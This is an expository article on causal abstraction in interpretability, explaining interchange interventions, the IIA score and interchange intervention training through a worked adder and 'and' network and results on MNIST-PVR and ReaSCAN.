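# Making a neural network realise a causal model, and how this differs from explaining a trained one

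## What it means for a network to realise a causal model

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A training procedure usually sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the correct ones. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

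Training produces a network that does a task, but no account of how it does it. In a blog post on causal explanation, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call it something of a paradox that anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication, yet can't learn by doing so whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Interpretability research looks for descriptions that do help with such questions.

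One approach in interpretability research, drawn from the theory of causation, counts a network as interpretable to the extent that its internal states, when changed, behave like the variables of a simpler model that people can read. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "interpretable" in this sense. Researchers can look for such a model in a network that is already trained, or they can choose the model first and then train or build a network to fit it. Both activities use the same definition and the same test, so people can easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

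### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents are the inputs, and variables that feed into no others are the outputs. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variable for light in the room has the value 1 if either bulb is on or daylight comes in.

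An intervention replaces a variable's usual rule with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. For example, removing the first bulb sets its variable to 0 regardless of the light switch. The rule for light in the room is unchanged, but is now applied to the new value. The notation $M_{V \leftarrow v}$ means the model $M$ with the rules for the variables $V$ replaced by the constant values $v$.

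Neural networks fit this definition. Every neuron is a variable, its parents are the neurons that feed into it, and its rule is the weighted sum followed by the non-linear function. A network and a five-line program are therefore both causal models, so it makes sense to ask whether one is a simplified version of the other. Networks are also unusually well suited to causal experiments. A researcher can set one activation to an exact value and rerun the network on the same input as often as she likes, which nobody can do with a neuron in a living brain.

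That leaves the question of which value to set. Zero is one option and random noise is another, but a network may never produce such values in normal use, and its reaction to them may say little about how it normally works. An interchange intervention takes the value from a second run of the same model. The researcher runs the model on a source input $s$ and records the value $v_s$ that the variables $V$ take. She then runs the model on a base input $b$ with $V$ held at $v_s$, and reads off the output:

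$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = \text{the output of } M_{V \leftarrow v_s} \text{ on input } b.$$

### An adder with three inputs

The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers without error. It has three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$, and one output. One conjecture is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum $S_1$, keeps the third number in a separate state $w$, and then adds $S_1$ and $w$. This conjecture is a small causal model. It serves as the target model, the simple, readable model that researchers test a network against or train a network to match.

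For the base input (1, 3, 5), the target model computes $S_1 = 4$ and $w = 5$, and outputs 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes $S_1 = 9$ and $w = 6$, and outputs 15. If we run the base again with $S_1$ held at the source's value of 9, the output should be 14, because the third number, $w$, is still 5.

Suppose the researcher conjectures that the network stores $S_1$ in the neuron $L_3$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the source, copies the activation of $L_3$ into the run on the base, and checks the output. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence for the conjecture. If the network and the target model agree under this intervention for every pair of inputs, then $L_3$ plays the role in the network that $S_1$ plays in the target model.

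The post does not specify its adder's weights. In the simplest adder of this shape, each hidden neuron copies one input ($L_1$ the first number, $L_2$ the second, $L_3$ the third) and the output neuron adds all three. Swapping $L_3$ then gives $1 + 3 + 6 = 10$, and the conjecture fails. But swapping $L_1$ and $L_2$ together gives $4 + 5 + 5 = 14$, and the same swap gives the right answer for every other pair of inputs. The two neurons together play the role of $S_1$, even though no single neuron holds the sum, because the rest of the network depends on them only through their sum.

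So whether a network passes the test depends on which part of it a researcher pairs with which variable. A network can also pass for more than one target model. By the same reasoning, the copying adder matches a model that adds the *last* two numbers first, with $L_2$ and $L_3$ as the pair, even though this model performs the steps in a different order from the original target.

### Alignment and constructive abstraction

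The alignment states which part of the network stands for which variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives it two components. The first, $\Pi$, sorts the network's neurons into groups. Each variable $X$ of the target model gets a non-empty group $\Pi_X$, no two groups overlap, and neurons that stand for no variable go into a leftover group. The second component is a set of translation rules, one for each variable, where $\pi_X$ turns the activations of $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. A rule may translate many activation patterns into the same value (in the copying adder, both (1, 3) and (2, 2) translate into $S_1 = 4$), and it may be undefined for patterns that never occur.

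The translation rules together yield a map $\tau$, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the target model. They also yield a map $\omega$, which turns an intervention on whole groups of neurons into an intervention on variables. Write $L$ for the network (the low-level model) and $H$ for the target model (the high-level one). Then $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

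$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under the intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take once every rule has run. On the left side of the equation, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the target model. If the two sides always match, we can use the small target model to work out reliably what an intervention on the network would do.

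Many natural-looking groupings fail this condition. Rubenstein and colleagues recall the long confusion about total cholesterol, which appeared to raise the risk of heart disease in some experiments and lower it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total equally but change the risk in opposite directions, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect. A causal model with the total as its only cause therefore cannot be an abstraction of the true model.

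The formal idea started in the same paper, which defined an exact transformation using a map between states and a map between interventions. Intervening in the low-level model and then mapping the result to the high-level model must give the same probability distribution as making the corresponding intervention in the high-level model directly. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this far too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide important differences between two models, and so can a convenient choice of the map between interventions, since that map is specified separately. They tightened the definition in steps by removing probabilities, making the map between states determine the map between interventions, and requiring the relation to take account of all potential interventions in the model rather than a hand-picked list. The last and strictest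 step is constructive abstraction, in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups and each group corresponds to one high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) adopted it to analyse trained networks.

Nobody writes down the translation rules for a real network's hidden neurons in advance, so Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe how to derive them from runs of the two models. The network and the target model are run on the same input, and the activations of the group are paired with the value of the variable. If one activation pattern is paired with two different values, no translation rule can cover both, and the abstraction relation does not hold under that alignment. This happens in the copying adder, where $L_3$ has the activation 5 on both (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 5), but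 $S_1$ is 4 on the first input and 9 on the second.

Saying that the network *realises* the target model is the same as saying that the target model *abstracts* the network. Both statements are always relative to a particular alignment, even when the alignment isn't mentioned.

### Scoring a partial match

The equation above either holds or fails, and large networks almost never satisfy it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to count how often the two models agree. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of matched interchange interventions after which the network and the target model give the same output:

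$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Val}(V_{In})|^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathrm{IntInv}(H^*, b, s, X) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi_X)\big)\Big].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{Val}(V_{In})$ is the set of possible inputs and $|\mathrm{Val}(V_{In})|$ their number, so the fraction in front divides by the number of ordered pairs of inputs.
- The sum runs over every choice of a base $b$ and a source $s$.
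- $X$ is the target variable under test, and $\Pi_X$ is the group of neurons aligned with it.
- $H^*$ is the target model with all its other intermediate variables cut out and their parents connected directly to their children.
- $\kappa$ converts the network's raw output into the target model's terms, for example by picking the class with the highest score.
- $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 when the equation inside the brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

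Suppose each of the copying adder's three inputs is 0 or 1, which gives 8 possible input combinations and 64 ordered pairs of base and source. With $S_1$ aligned to $L_1$ and $L_2$ together, all 64 interventions agree and the IIA is 1. With $S_1$ aligned to $L_3$, the network outputs $b_1 + b_2 + s_3$ after the swap, while the target model outputs $s_1 + s_2 + b_3$. These are equal for 20 of the 64 pairs, so a wrong alignment scores 31.25%. In 8 of those 20 pairs, base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the test only checks whether the network adds correctly. The other 12 agree by chance. An IIA figure means little without knowing what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same task, especially since chance agreement is common when a task has only two possible answers.

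With realistic inputs there are too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. The score is an average over that sample, so it can be 99% even if the network fails to match the target model on every input of one rare kind. Geiger and colleagues (2025) leave users to decide how close the match must be on which inputs. A safety case, for example, might require a perfect match on some inputs and allow a loose one on others. They also mention an earlier proposal by Beckers and others to score the worst case instead of the average. They treat the ordinary score, IIA, as a matter of degree. The higher it is, the more justified people are in reasoning about the target model instead of the network.

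### Explaining a network and making one

A researcher can vary three things in the IIA formula: the weights inside $L$, the target model $H$ and the alignment $\Pi$. To explain a trained network, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and searches for a target model and an alignment that score well. The search may go beyond groups of neurons to include learned alignment maps, which re-describe a layer's activations in new coordinates. To make a network realise a causal model, the researcher keeps the target model fixed, and usually the alignment, and changes the weights until the score is high. Interchange intervention training does this by using the target model's outputs after a swap as training labels for the network.

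When an explanation of a trained network scores low, the hypothesis is wrong and the researcher has to look for a better one. When the aim is to make a network realise a causal model, the researcher responds to a low score by keeping the hypothesis and changing the network. A successful explanation reveals something about a network that was trained for other reasons. Successfully making a network realise the model produces a new network with the wanted structure, but doesn't show whether any network trained without the causal model as a target has the same structure.

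Reviews of the field usually make a related distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines post-hoc analysis as applying external tools to a trained, fixed network, and includes causal interventions in this category. It classes a method as intrinsic if the method's readable parts are on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output directly.

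This is a weaker condition than realisation. A part can lie on the path, and changing it can change the output, but not necessarily *in the way a target model predicts*. The condition also does not cleanly separate explaining from making, which differ in who fixed the structure and when. If a post-hoc search finds that $L_1$ and $L_2$ jointly carry $S_1$, that readable part lies on the computing path just as much as one an engineer put there deliberately.

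### Four properties under one name

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that researchers used "interpretability" for different aims. Some meant transparency, where a person can follow the whole mechanism, its parts, or the training algorithm. Others meant explanations supplied afterwards. For networks and causal models, it helps to distinguish four properties.

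The first is correct behaviour, which means the network gives the right outputs. The second is realisation of a stated target model. The copying adder realises the target model under one alignment but not under another, even though its outputs are always correct.

Alignments also differ in how easy they are to find. A network may realise a readable model under an alignment that nobody would ever find. The three-neuron adder allows 12 ways of assigning neurons to $S_1$, to $w$ or to neither, if both variables must get at least one neuron, and for the copying adder exactly one of the 12 is right. With 20 neurons there are about 3.5 billion. The Stanford AI Lab researchers call the number of candidates for current networks astronomically large, and they used methods that needed less computation to guess which ones to test. An engineer who fixes the alignment before training already knows it,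 while an outsider who receives the same network without its documentation has to search for it.

The fourth property is intelligibility to people, which the definition of abstraction does nothing to ensure. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that every causal model is an exact transformation of itself, so a network's full wiring is a perfectly faithful description of the network, but a useless one. At the other extreme, every network realises a model that has only an input and an output variable and lists the network's own input-output behaviour. That model doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answers either. Since every network realises some causal model, saying that a network does so is informative only when the model is specified and has intermediate variables, and it is an explanation only when a person can follow that model.

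Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew a related distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it is true to how the network computes its output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Neither guarantees the other, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation does more harm than an obscure one, because people act on it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its internal steps match the network's own. They measure an explanation's complexity separately, and concede that complexity is harder to define than faithfulness because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and capacity.

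IIA measures explanatory faithfulness relative to a target model and an alignment. It does not measure whether a reader can understand the result, which depends on the choice of $H$. Researchers choose $H$ before training when they make a network realise it, but may choose it last when they explain a trained network.

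## A small network that is right for a different reason

When Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022, they illustrated it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network correctly computes the logical "and" of two inputs in every case, but it doesn't realise the target model they chose for it until after one small training step.

### Four correct answers

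The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. There are two hidden units, which only multiply and add:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

The output unit gives each of the two hidden values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, a weight of 1 and adds a constant, called the bias, of −1. The network's answer is true if $o = h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is greater than 0, that is, if the hidden values add up to more than 1.

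| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $o$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.05 | true |
| (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.50 | false |
| (false, true) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.45 | false |
| (false, false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network answers all four cases correctly. Each hidden unit mostly carries one input, but it also carries a little of the other (0.05). Without these small contributions, the sum for (true, true) would be 0.95, and the network would get that case wrong.

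### Thirty-two swaps

The target model has two intermediate variables. $V_1$ copies the first input, $V_2$ copies the second, and the output is "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The alignment pairs $h_1$ with $V_1$ and $h_2$ with $V_2$. The four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. For each pair we can swap either $h_1$ or $h_2$, so there are 32 interchange interventions.

Suppose we swap $h_1$. The target model now takes its first value from the source and its second from the base, so it predicts true whenever the source's first input and the base's second input are both true. This happens for four pairs:

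| Source (gives $h_1$) | Base (gives $h_2$) | Sum in the network | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | true |
| (true, true) | (false, true) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | false |
| (true, false) | (true, true) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | false |
| (true, false) | (false, true) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | false |

Three of the four interventions fail. Swapping $h_2$ gives the same sums with base and source exchanged, so three more fail. In the other 24 interventions, the target model predicts false, and the network always does too, because the sum never exceeds 0.60. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

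That figure makes the network look better than it is, because a network that always answered false would score 24/32, or 75%. The only two extra successes come from using (true, true) as both base and source, where the swap changes nothing. Whenever a swap does change something and the target model predicts true, the network gets it wrong. However, four of the six failures are exact ties at 1.00, and counting ties as true would raise the score to 93.75%.

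The failures have the same cause as the confusion over total cholesterol. The target model has a single value "true" for $V_1$, but the network has two versions of it, 0.50 and 0.45, with different effects. When $h_2$ is 0.55, the first version makes the answer true and the second makes it false.

### One training step

Suppose the base is (true, false), the source is (false, true), and we swap $h_2$. Both variables are then true in the target model, so IIT trains the network towards the answer true. But the network combines $h_1 = 0.45$ from the base with $h_2 = 0.50$ from the source, which gives $o = -0.05$ and the answer false.

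A logistic loss with a step size of 0.1 reproduces the published result to four decimal places. This loss first converts the output into a probability of "true",

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-o}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.05}} \approx 0.4875,$$

and then penalises the network by $-\log p$. The error is $1 - p \approx 0.5125$, and multiplying it by the step size gives 0.05125. Each parameter moves by this amount times the rate at which $o$ changes with that parameter:

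| Parameter | Rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bias | 1 | −1 | −0.9488 |
| Output weight of $h_1$ | 0.45 | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Output weight of $h_2$ | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight from $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5512 |
| The two leak weights | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The leak weights don't change because $h_1$ came from a run in which $x_2$ was 0, and $h_2$ came from a run in which $x_1$ was 0. The correction passes back through $h_1$ into the base run and through $h_2$ into the source run. In a larger network, both runs use the same weights below the swap, so those weights receive two corrections at once.

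The hardest case, the pair used for training, now gives $0.5012 \times 1.0231 + 0.5512 \times 1.0256 \approx 1.078$, well above the new threshold of 0.9488. The other mixed sums that should count as true come to about 1.13, while the largest sum that should count as false is 0.67. All 32 interventions now agree with the target model, so the IIA is 100%, and the four ordinary answers are still right.

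The loss on the training pair has only fallen from 0.718 to 0.631. Geiger and colleagues prove that a loss of zero guarantees that the target model abstracts the network, but this example shows that the target model can also abstract a network whose loss is above zero. They see this as an advantage of the method, since they don't expect training to bring the loss to zero.

### What the step changed

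The network had a complete explanation before anyone trained it on swaps. Substituting the hidden units into the output gives

$$o = 0.50\,x_1 + 0.55\,x_2 - 1,$$

which is a weighted sum compared with a threshold. Anyone can read it. Together with the two equations for the hidden units, it also predicts the result of every swap, including the six where the target model is wrong.

After the update, the formula is roughly $o = 0.564\,x_1 + 0.616\,x_2 - 0.949$, which is still a weighted sum compared with a threshold. Training changed the numbers, without explaining the mechanism, until a second description also fitted. In that description, one unit holds the first input, another holds the second, and the output is their "and".

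Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would have been enough to make the network realise the target model, without changing any weights. With the original weights, it gives four correct answers for any threshold from 0.55 up to (but not including) 1.05, and passes all 32 swaps for any threshold from 0.60 up to 0.95.

We can also keep the network and change the alignment. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a variant of the "and" network whose hidden weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we match each hidden unit to one input, this network also fails, because two of its 32 swaps give the wrong answer. But if we rotate the hidden layer's coordinates back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly the first and second inputs, and every swap succeeds. Geiger and colleagues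 call the earlier negative verdict "spurious", because nothing had justified the choice of coordinates.

The same remedy works for the 2022 network, though it requires a more general linear map than a rotation. The equations for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two equations in two unknowns, so we can solve them for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and use the solutions as coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate then puts the network in the same state as an input with $x_1$ from the source and $x_2$ from the base. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs, so it also gives the correct output after the swap, and the IIA is 100% with the original weights.

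IIT is still useful for someone who needs the original alignment to work, for example because they want to read or replace a single hidden unit.

### States that no input produces

The six failures put the hidden layer into the states (0.50, 0.50), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.50), and none of the four inputs produces any of these. Geiger and colleagues point this out for the pair they train on. One could therefore object to counting the failures against the network.

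The objection would rule out too many interventions. No two inputs give the same value of $h_1$, or the same value of $h_2$, so every swap between different inputs creates a new combination. These swaps make up 24 of the 32 interventions, and the network passes 18 of those 24. If we discard them all, only the eight cases with identical base and source remain, and Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that IIA on such cases is just input-output accuracy.

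In the usual test, each swapped value has to come from some run of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls such swaps "input-restricted interventions". This requirement restricts the separate values but not their combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can produce a state outside a set unless the set already contains every combination of its coordinates' values. For $h_1$ and $h_2$ that would take 16 states, and the network has four. In the solved coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, the four inputs already cover every combination, so no swap produces an unfamiliar state. The objection therefore applies to the unit-by-unit alignment but not to the one that uses $x_1$ and $x_2$.

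Whether unreachable states matter depends on what one wants to claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a system implements a computation when the two agree on what would happen in hypothetical cases as well as on what actually happens. On that view, four right answers don't show that a network implements the computation, since a lookup table would give them too. The failures also point to a practical weakness. Even without an intervention, the original network answers false if both inputs are 0.95 instead of 1, because its sum is then 0.9975. The updated network keeps answering true until the inputs drop to about 0.80.

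But the weighted sum is enough for someone who only wants to know how the network handles its four inputs, and the swaps add nothing to it. In a larger network, swaps could mislead, because they may create unusual states that activate normally inactive parts of the network.

Grant and colleagues studied this danger in three common kinds of intervention on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each kind produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A difference is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

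One example network has three hidden units and two classes, A and B. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. When the researcher adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B state, the decision flips to A as expected, but in one of the two class-B cases only the third unit causes the flip. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about the network's normal mechanism, even though it bypassed that mechanism.

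The "and" network has no such pathway. It uses the same two terms and threshold in every state, reachable or not, so we can learn from its six failures that its normal operation depends on both leaks to get (true, true) right. The case for taking unreachable states seriously is stronger here than it would be in a large non-linear network, though here we can also see this dependence directly in the weights.

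As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for an alignment. The penalty pulls the state after a swap towards the average of natural states with the right variable values. In the "and" network, the natural state with both variables true is (0.50, 0.55), exactly where the solved coordinates land. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues concede that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for recognising harmful cases.

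Later evidence suggests that distance from natural states is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. Two standard distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying those interventions on a gendered-pronoun task, and at best little better than guessing on a subject-verb agreement task. Some of the misleading interventions stayed closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

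It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked for successful interventions that relied on later units being active outside their normal range. They found almost none in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (at most 0.8%). In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the agreement task were suspect when they searched for an alignment at the last word and excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

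## Three networks trained to follow a given algorithm

The "and" network, with its two hidden units, needed only one training step. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues applied interchange intervention training (IIT) to three networks of ordinary size: an image classifier, a network that turns commands into movements, and a language model. For each, they wrote an algorithm as the target model, chose which part of the network should hold each variable, and compared IIT with other ways of using the same algorithm in training.

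### The loss and its guarantee

IIT makes the same swap in both models and penalises the network when its output differs from the target model's. For a target variable $X$ and its aligned group of neurons $\Pi_X$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H^*, b, s, X),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L^{\theta}, b, s, \Pi_X)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The formula for IIA compares the same two outputs, but it only counts how often they agree. A count can't guide training, because a small change in one weight usually leaves it exactly where it was. The loss works on the network's raw scores instead, so it changes smoothly with the weights. A target model with several intermediate variables has one such loss for each, and the ordinary loss on unswapped inputs is added to keep the network on its task.

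The weights below the swap receive two corrections. Let $v(s)$ be the activations of $\Pi_X$ on the source input, and let $r(b)$ be the remaining activations of the same layer on the base input. The upper part of the network computes its output from $v(s)$ and $r(b)$ together. The lower part computed each of them in a separate run, using the same weights $\theta_{\text{low}}$ both times. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ for this pair therefore has two terms:

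$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_{\text{low}}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v(s)}{\partial \theta_{\text{low}}} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}\,\frac{\partial r(b)}{\partial \theta_{\text{low}}}.$$

The first term corrects how the lower layers write the variable into its aligned neurons, and the second corrects what they write everywhere else. If the rest of the layer still carries the base's own value of $X$ and the upper layers use it, the output after the swap will be wrong. The second term then trains the lower layers to stop writing that value outside the aligned neurons. The weights above the swap process the mixture only once, so they get a single correction. Getting both corrections to the lower layers requires the gradient to flow back through the copied activations. If a programmer treated $v(s)$ as a fixed list of numbers, the first term would vanish.

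Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the target model is a causal abstraction of the network. They assume a loss function that is zero only when the network's output, translated by $\kappa$, equals the target model's output. The loss for a pair is never negative, so if the sum is zero, every pair has a loss of zero. The two models then agree on every swap, as the definition requires. The converse is false, since the "and" network passed all its swaps with a loss above zero.

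The converse has to fail for the method to be of any use, because cross-entropy, the loss in all three experiments, never quite reaches zero. For a single answer it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the target model's answer. The network can only prefer another answer if $p$ is at most one half, so every failed swap costs at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The share of failed swaps therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693:

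$$1 - \mathrm{IIA} \le \frac{\text{average loss}}{\log 2}.$$

If the average loss is 0.01, for example, at most 1.4% of swaps fail. The "and" network's answer on the training pair changed as the loss fell below 0.693.

Both results cover only the pairs of inputs in the sum, with one variable swapped at a time, under the chosen alignment. Later work sometimes omits these conditions. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses IIT to train a network that explains another one, says that IIT guarantees matching effects under intervention. The proof guarantees them only at zero loss, which training doesn't reach, and only for the inputs in the sum, which may not include the ones a user cares about.

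### Digits that point to other digits

The first task, MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval (MNIST-PVR), uses images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which other digit is the correct answer: the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9.

The target model has four intermediate variables, one for the value of each digit, and a rule that uses the first value to select one of the other three. The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier built from convolutions, which are filters that each process a small patch of the picture. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into quadrants and aligned each quadrant with the digit directly below it. Other partitions of the layer didn't work in their first trials, and neither did layers close to the output.

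In the training data, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3, the bottom-left digit was never 4, 5 or 6, and the bottom-right digit was never 0, 7, 8 or 9. Every digit was thus missing from exactly one of the three answer positions, and the test required digits in the positions where they had never appeared during training.

They compared several ways of training:

- Standard training used only pictures and correct answers.
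- Multi-task training also attached a simple classifier to each quadrant and adjusted the network until the classifier could read the digit's value there.
- Data augmentation cut a quadrant out of one picture, pasted it into a random quadrant of another, and used the target model to label the result.
- IIT swapped quadrants of the hidden layer. Because all four variables are digit values, the researchers gave them a shared type, which allowed them to copy the activations for one position into another.

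| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test | IIA, training data | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT without shared types | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

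The jump from 0.00% with standard training to 93.93% with IIT is the most striking result, but standard training is a weak comparison because it is never given the knowledge that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears. Multi-task training lacks this knowledge too, while IIT and augmentation both use it to fill gaps in the data. Shared types let IIT copy the activations for a 1 at the bottom left into the top-right position, where the network has never seen a 1, and then train the network to answer 1. Augmentation does the same with the pictures. IIT beats augmentation on the test by about three percentage points in both accuracy and IIA, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs for this task.

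Without the shared types, IIT could only copy a position's activations into the same position, and the gaps remained. The network trained this way has the highest IIA in the table on training data (99.47%) and the lowest on the test (16.88%). A network can thus realise a target model almost perfectly on its training inputs and fail to do so on new ones, even when the target model applies equally well to both.

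The augmented network's test IIA is 92.00%, although its hidden layer wasn't trained to match anything. The likely reason is the position of the aligned layer. Each activation there depends on a small patch of the picture, so pasting a new digit into the picture is similar to swapping the hidden quadrant above it, and a network that handles the first correctly will usually handle the second. Even standard training reached 88.80% on training data, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to the way convolutions keep information in its place. That figure should be compared with a baseline of about half, which a network would score if its output never changed after a swap. In any picture, two of the three possible answer digits are irrelevant, and swapping either leaves the target model's answer unchanged.

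The standard network answers none of the test pictures correctly, yet it passes 20.60% of swaps on them. This can happen because a swap can change which digit is the right answer, or replace that digit, and the new answer may be one the network has seen in that position. Test IIA therefore partly measures the same failure as test accuracy, so a low score doesn't show that the network's quadrants hold the wrong information.

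The multi-task network tests whether it is enough to make the information available at the right place. Its classifiers trained each quadrant to encode its digit, but its IIA on training data was only half a point higher than the standard network's. A classifier can read a value from a place even if the later layers don't use that value or get it from somewhere else. IIT makes the later layers use the value at the chosen place, because it trains the network so that a swap there changes the output.

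### Commands in a grid world

The second task comes from ReaSCAN, a benchmark in which a network reads a simple command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and a grid containing several objects. The network has to produce the sequence of actions that brings an agent to the right object. The target model first extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, then finds the object in the grid, works out how many rows and columns away it is, and produces the actions.

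The network processed the grid with a convolutional part and the command with a recurrent part, which takes words one after another. Geiger and colleagues took the 75 numbers that the network computes at the noun and assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. Of the 100 numbers that start off the action sequence, they assigned 50 to the row distance and 50 to the column distance. Nothing in the network's design favours such a division, so any correspondence between the first 25 numbers and the object's size has to come from training.

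They tested the network on four kinds of command that were missing from its training data:

- **Novel colour:** commands about yellow squares, after training on yellow circles and red squares.
- **Novel size:** commands about small cylinders, after training on big cylinders and small squares.
- **Novel direction:** objects to the south-west of the agent, which starts facing east and needs three left turns to reach them.
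- **Novel length:** sequences of 11 to 13 actions, after training on at most 10.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, and the second is the IIA, which also counts only entirely correct sequences.

| Training | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
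| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

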